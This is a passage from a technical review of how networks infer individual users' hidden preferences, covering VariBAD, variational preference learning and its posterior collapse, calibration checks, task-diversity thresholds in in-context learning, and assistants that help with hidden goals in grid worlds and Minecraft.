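where E is the average over values of m drawn from the encoder's bell curve. The prediction term rewards useful values of m, and the divergence term charges for every change of belief, so the encoder should move only when the new evidence is worth it. Including future events matters because the encoder then has to draw conclusions about situations the agent hasn't met yet. The policy receives the variance as well as the mean, so it can explore when the belief is uncertain.

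Zintgraf and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent searched the squares systematically, and the decoder's probability of reward fell to zero on squares the agent had visited. From the third episode, the agent did as well as one that knew where the goal was. A Bayes-optimal agent does so from the second episode, while Thompson sampling, which picks one possible goal at random and goes directly to it, needs six episodes.

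This is good evidence of near-optimal updating, but the grid has so few possible goals that training could cover them all, and an agent could succeed by recognising them. In two of the harder tests, the only tasks were making a simulated animal run forwards and making it run backwards. Zintgraf and colleagues expected trouble with tasks outside the training distribution, because the encoder would update incorrectly and the policy would not be able to interpret the resulting unfamiliar beliefs.

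### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to people who compare chatbot responses. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) replaces the merged reward model with one that adjusts to each user.

The history h is a handful of comparisons by the same person. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results into the mean and variance of a bell curve, q(z | h). The vector z is the latent user code. It has no preset meaning and takes on whatever meaning helps to predict choices. The reward model then gives each new response y a score r(y, z), so the same response can score high for one user and low for another. Training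 maximizes

E[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − β × KL(q(z | h) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, N(0, I) is a standard bell curve used as the prior for every user, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that prior. VPL needs only several comparisons from the same person, not the true θ that Humplik and colleagues' belief module requires.

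Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and prefers whichever response scores higher on it. With two types of user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

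VPL still outperformed the single reward model when a quarter of the choices in each history were reversed. When half were reversed, the histories carried no information and VPL did no better than the single reward model. A Bayesian predictor would also rely on what it knew about the population at that point, so this is good evidence that VPL's advantage came from the histories. In separate robot simulations, asking users about the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

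However, the test users belonged to the same two or four types as the training users. The encoder only had to identify each user's type to do well, so these results show that it can recognize types but don't test whether it can infer individual preferences.

### Posterior collapse

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL on newer language models and found that the user code often carried no information. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with latent codes.

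The penalty in VPL's objective falls to zero if the encoder outputs N(0, I) for every user. The code is then random noise, so the reward model performs best by ignoring it. Once it does, the encoder gets no training signal that could make the code useful. The result is a single reward model for all users, which is the population-average strategy. Kim and Kim suggest this happens because histories made of long, varied texts are hard to compress, which makes the codes unreliable early in training, and because the reward model can predict many choices from the responses alone.

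To detect collapse, they counted "active units", the dimensions of the code whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. The table gives their results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using the penalty at which VPL was relatively stable.

| | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, accuracy | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| VPL, accuracy | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| VPL, active units | 88% | 0% |
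| Kim and Kim's repaired version, accuracy | 63.3% | 61.6% |

With four types, the code collapsed completely at all three penalty strengths tested, and also in a larger model. Weakening the penalty did not prevent collapse. With two types, about 90% of VPL's units were active at the middle penalty strength, but none were active when the penalty was ten times weaker.

The two-type column also shows that an active code does not prove personalization. Most of VPL's code varied between users, yet VPL was hardly more accurate than a model without a code. A code can vary with the topics in a user's history, for example, without capturing anything about what the user prefers.

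Kim and Kim test for collapse by reversing every choice in a user's history, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. The mean of the code changes sign if the encoder works and stays the same if it has collapsed. Their fix adds a training term that rewards this mirroring, and it also lets the posterior take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. The fix prevented collapse in every setting in their main comparison.

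These results look much worse for VPL than the original ones, but the tests probably differed. Poddar and colleagues had removed comparisons on which all the user types agreed, so a single reward model scored at chance with two types. In Kim and Kim's test, a single model reached 62%, which suggests that the types agreed more often and that personalization could help less. The base models also differed. At the least, VPL's early success did not carry over reliably to a new setting.

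Researchers still build on VPL. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts it to preference data more generally, and *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) starts from its bell-curve encoder and penalty. But newer, simpler methods compete with it. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared VPL and five other personalized methods with a small ranking network on explaining recommendations. The ranker reuses the vector that a language model produces when it reads the user's profile, and has no user code of its own. It matched the personalized reward models without any labelled comparisons from the users.

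### A calibration test that the prior can pass

Simulation-based calibration is the usual check on a network that outputs posteriors. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The tester draws a user's θ from the prior, simulates a history and gives it to the network. The tester then draws, say, 99 values from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true θ. If the posterior is correct, the true value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution given the history, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and a histogram of the counts over many simulated users should be flat.

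A network that ignores the history and always returns the prior also passes. The proof takes three steps:

1. The tester drew the true θ from the prior.
2. The network's 99 values are also draws from the prior, and they are independent of the true θ because the network ignored the history.
3. The true θ is therefore one of 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any place in their order.

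The histogram is exactly flat, even though the network has learned nothing about any individual traveller. For example, suppose the travellers with Beta(3,2) rates each take five trips and the network returns Beta(3,2) for all of them. The table shows the average share of the network's draws that fall below the true train rate.

| Trips by train, out of five | Share of travellers | Draws below the true rate |
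|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 19% | 34% |
| 3 | 24% | 49% |
| 4 | 24% | 65% |
| 5 | 17% | 80% |
| All travellers | 100% | 50% |

A correct posterior would give 50% in every row. The network overestimates the rates of people who fly and underestimates those of people who take the train. These errors cancel exactly in the total, so the standard test cannot detect the population-average strategy.

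Modrák and colleagues fix this by ranking a quantity that depends on the history as well as on θ. They recommend the likelihood, the probability of the user's history given θ. The tester calculates it for each draw and compares it with the likelihood of the true θ. Because the posterior favours values that make the history probable, the true θ tends to have a higher likelihood than draws from the prior, whatever the history was. Among travellers who always took the train, its likelihood is higher than that of 80% of the network's draws on average, and among those who never did, the average is 88%. Both errors are now in the same direction, so they no longer cancel.

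In Modrák and colleagues' experiments, this took only a handful of simulations to expose a program that returned the prior. Programs that ignored only part of the data were harder to detect. When the program ignored one of three data points, the test needed about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of twenty, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed little sign of the problem even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed it fairly quickly. A tester checking whether an assistant overlooks corrections in a long conversation should therefore use the likelihood of those corrections, not of the whole conversation.

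The likelihood is easy to calculate for the travellers but may be hard for a simulated user who writes free text. Kühmichel and colleagues describe training another network to estimate likelihoods from simulations, which adds a source of error.

Another check is posterior contraction, which measures how far the posterior narrows as evidence arrives:

contraction = 1 − (variance of posterior ÷ variance of prior).

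A network that returns the prior has a contraction of 0. In the travel example, the correct posterior's contraction averages n/(5 + n) after n trips, which is 50% after five trips and 95% after 100. A network well below these figures is not using all the evidence.

Contraction should be measured together with calibration, because a posterior can be narrow and wrong. The recogniser that allows only rates of 0.9 and 0.3 reaches over 99% contraction after one train trip and four flights. If the test users come from the same two-person list, it also passes simulation-based calibration, even with the likelihood as the test quantity, because its posterior is exactly right for that population. It fails the calibration test if the tester draws new users' rates from Beta(3,2).

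### When real users differ from the simulated ones

An amortized network that passes every test on simulated users may still fail on real ones. If the simulator is wrong, the network can make a kind of error that exact Bayesian updating cannot. Kühmichel and colleagues compare amortized inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that computes the posterior afresh for each dataset. When Markov chain Monte Carlo works properly, it returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. An amortized network has only learned to approximate this posterior for the kinds of history the simulator produces. For other histories, its output may not correspond to any coherent update.

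Schmitt and colleagues demonstrated this with reaction times from psychological experiments. The network and the slower method gave nearly the same posteriors when the simulator was right, but disagreed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered, which the simulator left out. The network's wrong posteriors can look normal, so Schmitt and colleagues advise against looking for the problem in the posterior itself.

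Their detection method instead uses the network's summary of the data. During training, an extra term pushes the summaries of simulated datasets into a known bell-shaped distribution. The method then measures how far the summaries of real data lie from that distribution and flags large distances. It needs no real data during training, and it detected simulator errors in toy problems and in models of cells, decisions and epidemics.

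Simpler checks don't need a trained network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends first plotting basic statistics of the simulated data and checking whether the real data fall within their range. This is quick but can miss subtler differences. A more thorough check is to estimate the probability density of the simulated data and see whether the real data fall where that density is exceptionally low.

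These checks would work on the recogniser after enough trips. Its two training users take about 30 or about 90 trains in 100 trips. A newcomer who takes 60 is more than six standard deviations from either, and any of these methods should detect the difference. If the newcomer has taken three trains in five trips, the checks would find nothing unusual, because both training users produce such histories fairly often. An assistant can therefore be wrong about an unusual person for some time before that person's history looks unusual.

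Some people differ from the simulated users in ways the network cannot detect. Schmitt and colleagues found that a summary network with the minimum number of outputs missed errors in the simulated noise, and that larger summaries could reveal more. A network trained on travellers who each take the train at a fixed rate needs to keep only the number of train trips. Someone who takes the train all winter and flies all summer may have an ordinary total, so a summary that keeps only the total would not reveal the difference. To detect such people, developers need summaries that retain details that were unnecessary for inferring the simulated users' preferences.

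Other researchers try to make inference tolerate a wrong simulator. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) fits a model of the gap between simulated and real data. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) offers a test of whether the simulator fits, and confidence sets that stay valid when it doesn't. These sets are for the θ whose simulated behaviour is closest to the real behaviour. For the newcomer whose rate is 0.6, the closer of the recogniser's two rates by Kullback–Leibler divergence is still 0.3.

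## Controlled experiments: how many training users it takes

In theory, training on a fixed list of simulated users favours recognition, but networks don't always reach the lowest possible loss. Researchers have tested this in small experiments that use statistical puzzles in place of users. Each puzzle has hidden parameters that the network must work out from examples, as an assistant must work out θ. In these experiments, researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect recogniser would predict. Networks trained on enough different puzzles no longer match those predictions, and they predict well on puzzles that were not in the training set.

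### Regression problems as users

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. To read each problem as a user, suppose that a hotel has eight features, such as its price and its distance from the centre, which form a list of numbers x. A user has eight hidden weights, w, for how much each feature matters to them, and gives the hotel the rating

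y = w·x + noise,

where w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The noise has variance 0.25, so a rating is typically about half a point off. The network sees 16 hotels in turn and predicts each rating from the user's earlier ones. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network adapts to the examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

Raventós and colleagues drew M users, taking each of their weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They kept this list fixed and took every training history from someone on it. Two reference formulas show what the network could have learned. The first is the best possible predictor for users on the list:

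estimate of w = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, with vᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Here wᵢ are the weights of training user i, σ² is the noise variance, and Eᵢ is the total squared error that wᵢ would have made on the ratings so far. The formula compares the newcomer with everyone on the list and blends the closest matches, so it is a recognition strategy. The second formula is ridge regression:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

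Each row of X holds the features of one hotel rated so far, y holds the ratings, and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero, the population mean, when few hotels have been rated. Ridge regression doesn't use a list, and it is Bayes-optimal for anyone whose weights come from the same bell curve, so it counts as individual inference.

With a single feature that always equals 1, ridge regression estimates a user's weight as the sum of their ratings divided by n + 0.25, where n is the number of ratings. Suppose the list holds two users, with weights 1 and −1, and a newcomer's ratings average 0.2. The recogniser estimates the newcomer's weight at 0.66 after one rating of 0.2, and very close to 1 after four ratings. Ridge regression estimates 0.16 after one rating and 0.19 after four.

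### A threshold in the thousands

With up to about 64 training users, the network predicted like the recogniser, so its results were excellent for those users and poor for new ones. With more training users, its predictions became more like those of ridge regression.

To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more histories without adding users. With up to 2^14 (16,384) users, the extra training helped the network memorise the list. Somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 (32,768) users, the effect reversed, and extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression. A smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, had its threshold at about 2^11.5, or 2,900 users.

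The experiments also included imaginary users halfway between two people on the list. With 32 training users, the network did as badly on them as the recogniser. With 1,024, it did better than the recogniser but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

Even 32,768 users are sparse in eight dimensions. A typical new user's weights form a vector of length 2.8, and the nearest training user's vector is still about 0.9 away. Adopting the nearest user's weights would therefore put predictions off by about 0.9, nearly twice the size of the noise. The network also beat a softened recogniser, in which Raventós and colleagues replaced each training user with a cloud of similar ones, so approximate memory of the training users doesn't explain its success.

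The recogniser has the lowest loss on the listed users, so a network that matches ridge regression has not fully minimised its training loss, and it works for new users only for that reason. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it is not optimal for the listed users. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayes-optimal for the wider population the list was drawn from.

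The conflict between old and new users may be milder in other settings. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) covers nonlinear problems in which the output is a curved function of one weighted sum, as when a hotel's rating levels off once the hotel is good enough. Larger pools of tasks narrowed the gap between seen and unseen tasks for both types of learner studied. As the gap narrowed, a kernel learner, which uses fixed features, became less accurate on its training tasks, while a learner that forms its own features mainly improved on new tasks.

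### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises only roughly in proportion to the number of weights per user. Raventós and colleagues found it at about 2^14 users for 8 weights, 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. A recogniser could do equally well on new users only if its list grew exponentially with the number of weights.

Adding layers or width to the small network also increased the number of training users it needed, presumably because it could memorise more of them. Widening the large network made no difference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered the number needed but also reduced accuracy. A developer who moves to a bigger model and keeps the same set of personas could therefore end up with an assistant that recognises those personas instead of inferring a user's preferences.

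Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a simplified transformer mathematically. It has one layer, without the usual nonlinear steps, and about d² adjustable numbers, where d is the number of weights per user. They measure generalization by

gap = error on new users − error on training users.

The gap is zero for ridge regression, which treats both groups alike. For the simplified transformer with a list of k users, very long histories and plenty of training data, the gap is proportional to 1 − k/d when k is less than d, and disappears once k exceeds d. With shorter histories, it shrinks in proportion to d/k. The transformer has to learn the directions in which users vary, and a list of fewer than d users leaves some directions out.

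For d = 8, that theory predicts the transition at about eight users, while Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000. The comparison is loose because the theory assumes a very large d. Still, unlike the simplified network, the full transformer can represent the recogniser exactly. This suggests that a few dozen varied users may be enough to teach a network how to infer weights, and that the thousands more stop it from memorising.

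The variety of the users matters as well as their number. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on groups of tasks, where each group varied in only some directions. For example, some training users might differ only in how they weigh price and comfort, and the rest only in how they weigh location and noise. Kwon and colleagues proved that, given long histories, a simplified transformer also predicts users who care about all four, although none appeared in training. If a new user's weights lie at an angle φ to the space spanned by the training users' weights, the squared error rises by q sin²φ, where q is the number of directions spanned. At 30 degrees, this increase is a quarter of the variance in the ratings, and longer histories don't reduce it. A GPT-2 model, which is a full transformer, showed the same pattern.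 If no persona cares about wheelchair access, for example, training on another 10,000 personas of the same kind won't teach the assistant to notice a user who does.

### Inference that appears and then fades

Networks can switch strategies during training. In Raventós and colleagues' runs with the small network and fewer users than the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then drifted back towards recognition. With more users, it came closest to ridge regression later in training. Up to about 1,000 users, quadrupling the number of users roughly doubled the time it took to reach that point.

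Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain this order with a version of the train-or-plane example that has more options. Each of D users picks among K options with fixed probabilities. Individual inference starts from one imaginary choice for each option, so after t real choices it gives an option the probability

(times chosen + 1) / (t + K).

The same inference rule works for every user, so a network has to estimate about K² numbers to learn it, however many users there are. Recognition requires every user's probabilities, which is about D × K numbers. If the list of users is long enough, the network can therefore learn inference first. Recognition takes over when the training data contains more than D × K choices in total, which means the average user has made more choices than there are options. One-layer transformers matched both predictions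 without any fitted constants.

For 1,000 users and 20 options, the change would come at around 20 choices per user. Simulated users who each take part in hundreds of conversations would quickly pass that number. Cagnetta and Christensen also tested the version of each network that did best on fresh histories from the training users. Once there was enough data for recognition, these versions became worse at predicting new users. A developer who chooses between versions of an assistant by testing them on training users may therefore pick the one that is better at recognising those users.

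By this measure, Raventós and colleagues had more than enough data. Their standard run used 128 million histories of 16 ratings each, or about 7,800 ratings per hidden weight with 32,768 users. A shortage of data therefore can't be why the network failed to recognise its users.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on tasks that each consisted of a table of probabilities for moving from one of ten states to the next. The transformers developed separate circuits for recognition and inference, and there were two thresholds in the number of training tasks.

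The first threshold, at about 94 tasks, arises because the inference and memorising circuits compete during training. The inference circuit takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, while memorising takes longer with more tasks. Whichever circuit develops faster receives more of the training signal and slows the other. Near the threshold, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same tasks from different random starting points, and some learned to infer while others never did. Two assistants trained on the same personas could likewise differ in whether they learn to infer preferences.

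They also found that slowing the inference circuit doubled the number of tasks needed, and that giving the network the identity of each task increased it about tenfold. Personas recognisable from their opening line may help an assistant memorise in the same way.

The second threshold, estimated at about 7,000 tasks, appears to be the most tasks the network can store. Between the two thresholds, inference appears and later gives way to recognition. Above the second, inference should last. The estimate is extrapolated from how long inference lasted on shorter task lists, because the switch to recognition would take too long to observe near the limit.

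Wurgaft and colleagues describe the whole process as a trade between fit and complexity. After N training steps, the log odds that the network uses recognition rather than inference are

γ × N^(1−α) × (recognition's advantage in loss) − (its extra complexity).

The extra complexity comes from storing the list of users. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing the code and data each strategy needs, and weight it by a constant β. Early in training, this weighted complexity outweighs recognition's predictive advantage, so the network infers. That advantage grows with training, and the network eventually switches to recognition. A longer list adds complexity and also reduces recognition's advantage, because the two strategies make more similar predictions, so the time until the switch grows faster than the number of users. Larger networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less,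 and they memorised more.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants, α, β and γ, for each type of problem, and the strategy weights they calculated correlated at 0.98 or more with the behaviour of the trained networks. The account explains less than this accuracy suggests, because the constants come from the same networks whose behaviour it describes. Cagnetta and Christensen, by contrast, derive their crossover from the data alone.

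Researchers disagree about whether inference lasts when there are many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer and found the threshold unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly from inference towards recognition even with many tasks, though they allow that the switch could take infinitely long. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the switch inevitable as data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. The storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would be one such limit, so these findings may be compatible.

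The problem arises only when users repeat. If a formula generates θ, developers can draw a new user for every episode, so the system has no fixed list of users to memorise. Language-model personas and records of real people are harder to obtain in unlimited numbers, so developers tend to reuse them.

Language models also switch between stored patterns and the evidence in the prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which the examples in the prompt carried reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. The models frequently switched between following the examples and giving the usual label. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently gave the usual label, while large ones often followed the examples. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger networks memorise more, because the tests differ. A large model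 may store more users and also better detect when a prompt contradicts what it has stored.

### How many users an assistant that acts needs

All these networks only make predictions. For agents trained by reward, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, bound the regret, which is how far an agent falls short of Bayes-optimal behaviour on new tasks. Their method estimates the distribution of tasks from n examples by placing a small bell curve around each one, then trains the agent on tasks drawn from those curves. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

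(log n / n)^(a/(2a+d)),

where d is the number of parameters that describe a task and a, at most 1, measures how smoothly the distribution varies. Take a = 1 and ignore the logarithm. Halving this bound then takes 8 times as many tasks if one parameter describes them, and 1,024 times as many if eight do.

That is an upper bound for any distribution of the required smoothness, so an agent may need far fewer tasks. Raventós and colleagues' threshold only doubled when the number of weights doubled. Their users came from a simple bell curve, and ridge regression is a simple rule that suits it.

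Rimon and colleagues improve the bound for tasks that have many parameters but vary mainly in a few directions. The exponent then depends on the number of those directions instead of the number of parameters, but the bound gains an error term for finding the directions. The number of personas alone is therefore a poor measure of how well they cover a population. A thousand personas might each have 50 traits, but if income, age and family size largely determine the rest, the personas vary in only a few independent ways, and a thousand may be enough to cover that variation well.

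In their experiment, an agent trained with VariBAD searched for a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle, so one number described each task. The agent failed on new goals after training on 10, but was nearly optimal after training on 40. With 20 or 30 training goals, adding "dream" tasks from the bell curves improved its results modestly. Making new tasks by averaging old ones worked less well, perhaps because the average of two points on a half-circle lies inside it, where goals never appear. Averaging two personas could likewise produce a user unlike any real person.

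The required number also changes if people fall into a limited number of types. Rimon and colleagues give a bound for this case that shrinks roughly with the square root of the ratio of types to training tasks. An assistant that could recognise every type would then also be the right one for new users.

### From regression tasks to people

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models real preferences much as the regression users are modeled, representing each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. It proves a bound on the model's error that depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of examples. In its experiments, personalization helped more when there were more raters and they disagreed more.

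In that work the features have to be learned, whereas Raventós and colleagues gave their network all eight. They also drew every weight independently from the same bell curve. Real tastes are correlated, which should reduce the number of users needed, but they also form clusters and include rare combinations. An assistant trained on a clustered population will rightly start by treating a newcomer as part of a common cluster, and will need more evidence to recognise an exception. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme weights, and the network again learned the matching optimal rule. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the bell curve, but it doesn't test clusters or correlations.

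The figure of 32,768 comes from one network, one length of training and one kind of problem, so it is not a general target for how many personas to write. The first threshold in Gibson and colleagues' experiment was more than a hundred times lower. Developers can look for their own threshold by training on persona lists of several lengths and tracking the gap between familiar and new users as training continues. If the gap widens, the assistant is moving towards recognising familiar users, and the list is too short for that model and training time.

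## Simulated worlds: assistants trained to help with a hidden goal

An assistant often has to act before it knows what the person wants, and a wrong action can be worse than none. Researchers study this problem in simulated worlds where one player knows the goal and another has to help with it.

### Lemons or plums

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant network together with a partner network that stands in for a human user. The two players move around a grid of 25 squares that holds ten objects of two kinds, and only the partner is told which kind to collect. The pair gains a point for each correct object and loses one for each wrong object, whichever player picks it up. A game lasts ten moves. The assistant doesn't receive the score during the game, so it can infer the target only from its partner's actions.

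In one version, every move by the partner carries a 0.4-point penalty, which gives the partner a reason to leave the collecting to the assistant. The table shows the average joint reward on 100 layouts that did not appear in training.

| Assistant | Partner moves freely | Partner's moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Trained, with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Trained, without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
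| None (partner alone) | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Both trained assistants see the whole grid at every move, and the one without memory lacks only a record of what has happened so far. The 1.6-point gap between them in the last column is therefore good evidence that the other assistant uses its partner's history. Knowing the target from the start adds only another 0.4 points.

The gap may understate the value of the history, because both players start in the centre, so the partner's current position reveals something about its earlier moves even to an assistant without memory. When the partner could move freely, the assistant without memory never collected anything. That is sensible for an assistant with no clue about the target, because a random object is worth zero on average if both kinds are equally likely.

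However, these results can't distinguish recognition from inference. The test layouts were new, but the target was always one of two kinds, both of which had appeared in the assistant's training. An assistant that only recognised which of these two goals its partner had would be Bayes-optimal here and would make the same choices as one that infers. Distinguishing the two would require testing with a partner who has a new goal, such as one who prefers lemons but will accept a plum if it is much closer.

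The assistants also learned to interpret one particular partner. In a simpler game from Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), *Training an Interactive Helper*, the partner picked up the first object if it was the right kind and stood still if it wasn't. The helper learned to treat standing still as a sign that the object was the wrong kind, and the pair averaged 9.29 points out of a possible 10, compared with 5.99 for a partner alone. The helper might misinterpret a human player who stood still for another reason, such as to read the instructions.

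Ten people later took the partner's place in the larger game, collecting lemons or plums. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. Woodward and colleagues report that people averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with their original partners. In 12% of the assisted games, the assistant pursued the wrong fruit throughout. The other assisted games averaged 4.7, so misreading the goal explains the whole gap between people and the original partners. These averages imply a score of about half a point when the assistant misread the goal, roughly three points less than people scored alone.

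Woodward and colleagues attribute the misreadings to habits that each pair developed in training. In one experiment, each pair always made its first move in the same direction, but that direction differed between pairs. The researchers suggest training each assistant with a population of partners. Simulated users should therefore vary both in their preferences and in how they show them.

In the same experiments, an assistant learned to ask questions. Woodward and colleagues told the assistant the target in half the games, so the partner had less reason to volunteer it. They also limited both players' view to neighbouring squares. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved into the partner's view. The partner then went to look at the object and took another step towards it only if it was worth collecting. Nobody had programmed this exchange, which emerged because it raised the joint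 reward.

### Learning by watching

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict agents' behaviour but not to help them. Besides the randomly moving agents described earlier, they created agents that plan a route to one of four coloured objects in a small maze. The network used an agent's behaviour in past mazes to predict what that agent would do in a new one.

In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for moving, so they usually took the nearest object. When an agent walked past nearer objects to reach an orange one, the network predicted that the agent would go for orange from anywhere in the next maze. When an agent took the nearest object, which happened to be green, the network mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object again. These predictions reflected the fact that a short walk to a green object is weak evidence of a preference for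 green.

A harder test used agents that were themselves trained networks. There were three kinds of agent (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), each with four possible favourite objects. The observer was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 new ones. The new agents came from the same twelve combinations of kind and favourite, and differed from the training agents only in the random seed used to train them, so recognising twelve types would have been enough to do well on the test.

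The observer's predictions depended on what it had seen of each agent. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it the summary of a different agent's past, its average loss in predicting the test agents' moves rose from 0.73 to 1.69, which was worse than the 1.12 of a network with no information about the agent's behaviour. But a recogniser's loss would also rise if it received the wrong person's history, so this result does not rule out that the observer was a recogniser.

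The close match to Bayes' rule on randomly moving agents is only slightly stronger evidence of inference. The test agents had new preferences, but only four numbers describe each agent, so a blend of 1,000 stored cases would be hard to distinguish from inference, as with the travellers' train rates.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that the observer could handle some situations missing from its training. In certain mazes, the objects swapped places while the agent was too far away to see. The observer, which could see the whole maze, predicted that the agent would still head for the place where it had last seen its favourite. It predicted this even when no swaps had occurred in training. This is generalisation to a new event rather than a new preference, but inferring preferences also requires it, because someone who goes to an empty cupboard may still want the biscuits that used to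 be there.

### Help that doesn't depend on the person

In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) used a network of this kind to help an agent that walks to one of four goals on a small grid, where a wall may stand in its way. The helper first sees the opening steps of four earlier walks by the same agent. It then decides, once, whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Opening the shortcut deducts a point, as does every step the agent takes, so all the scores are negative.

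| Helper | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Decides without having watched the agent | −4.82 |
| Watches the agent, trained by reward alone | −4.66 |
| Watches the agent, after practice at predicting agents' moves | −4.59 |
| Knows the agent's goal | −4.48 |

The helper that hasn't watched the agent learned a single policy that works reasonably well across agents. For example, it opens the wall if all four goals are on the far side and leaves it closed if they are all on the near side. This policy achieves about half of the improvement from always opening the wall to knowing the goal. Watching the agent closes up to two thirds of the remaining gap. Comparing only against the fixed policies would therefore attribute to inference a lot of help that doesn't require it.

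The helper that watched the agents sorted them into four clusters, one for each goal. Keurulainen and colleagues tested it on the same four types of agent it trained with, so this result too is consistent with the helper recognizing types it had already seen. They also found that training it to predict agents' moves worked as well as training it to name their goals. This is useful because developers can record people's actions far more easily than their goals.

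An assistant can also be useful without representing goals at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes assistants whose objective is to increase a person's influence over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment. These assistants helped in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, and in a grid with obstacles. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to language models trained to bring a person quickly to the next real decision. This kind of help can be useful whatever the person's goal is, so a helpful assistant hasn't necessarily inferred anything about them.

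### Building a house from a hidden plan

The assistant in Laidlaw and colleagues' study helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, but cannot see the plan for the house. There are over 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The houses come from a collection that study participants built, with separate sets for training and testing.

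An assistant that recalled a training house would therefore rarely have the right plan for a test house. The task is easier than the number 10^400 suggests, though, because real houses have regular features, such as level walls and roofs that meet them. An assistant can use these to work out the plan of a new house from a few blocks.

The table shows results on test houses with a simulated human that imitates real players. Building actions are blocks placed or broken.

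| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

PPO could easily build a house when the network saw the plan, so the difficulty came from having to act without it. A correct block earns a point, the wrong type of block in the right place earns nothing, and a block where the space should stay empty loses a point. The expected reward for placing a block is therefore

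P(exactly the right block) − P(the space should stay empty).

Early in training, the network cannot predict the house, so the reward for building is usually negative. Doing nothing brings no penalty, so PPO learns to do nothing. The assistant also shares one reward with the human, whose actions change the score and make the effect of the assistant's own actions harder to detect. To do better, PPO has to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time, from this noisy score. Once the network has stopped building, it gets little experience that would teach it to build well.

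Laidlaw and colleagues tried to improve PPO by rewarding only the assistant's own actions and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks, which produced the version that built 7%. They also trained the network to predict the house as an extra output, but no version with this addition built more than 3%. An assistant also needs a way to use its predictions when choosing what to do.

### Four heads and a search

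AssistanceZero provides that link. Its network reads the history and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
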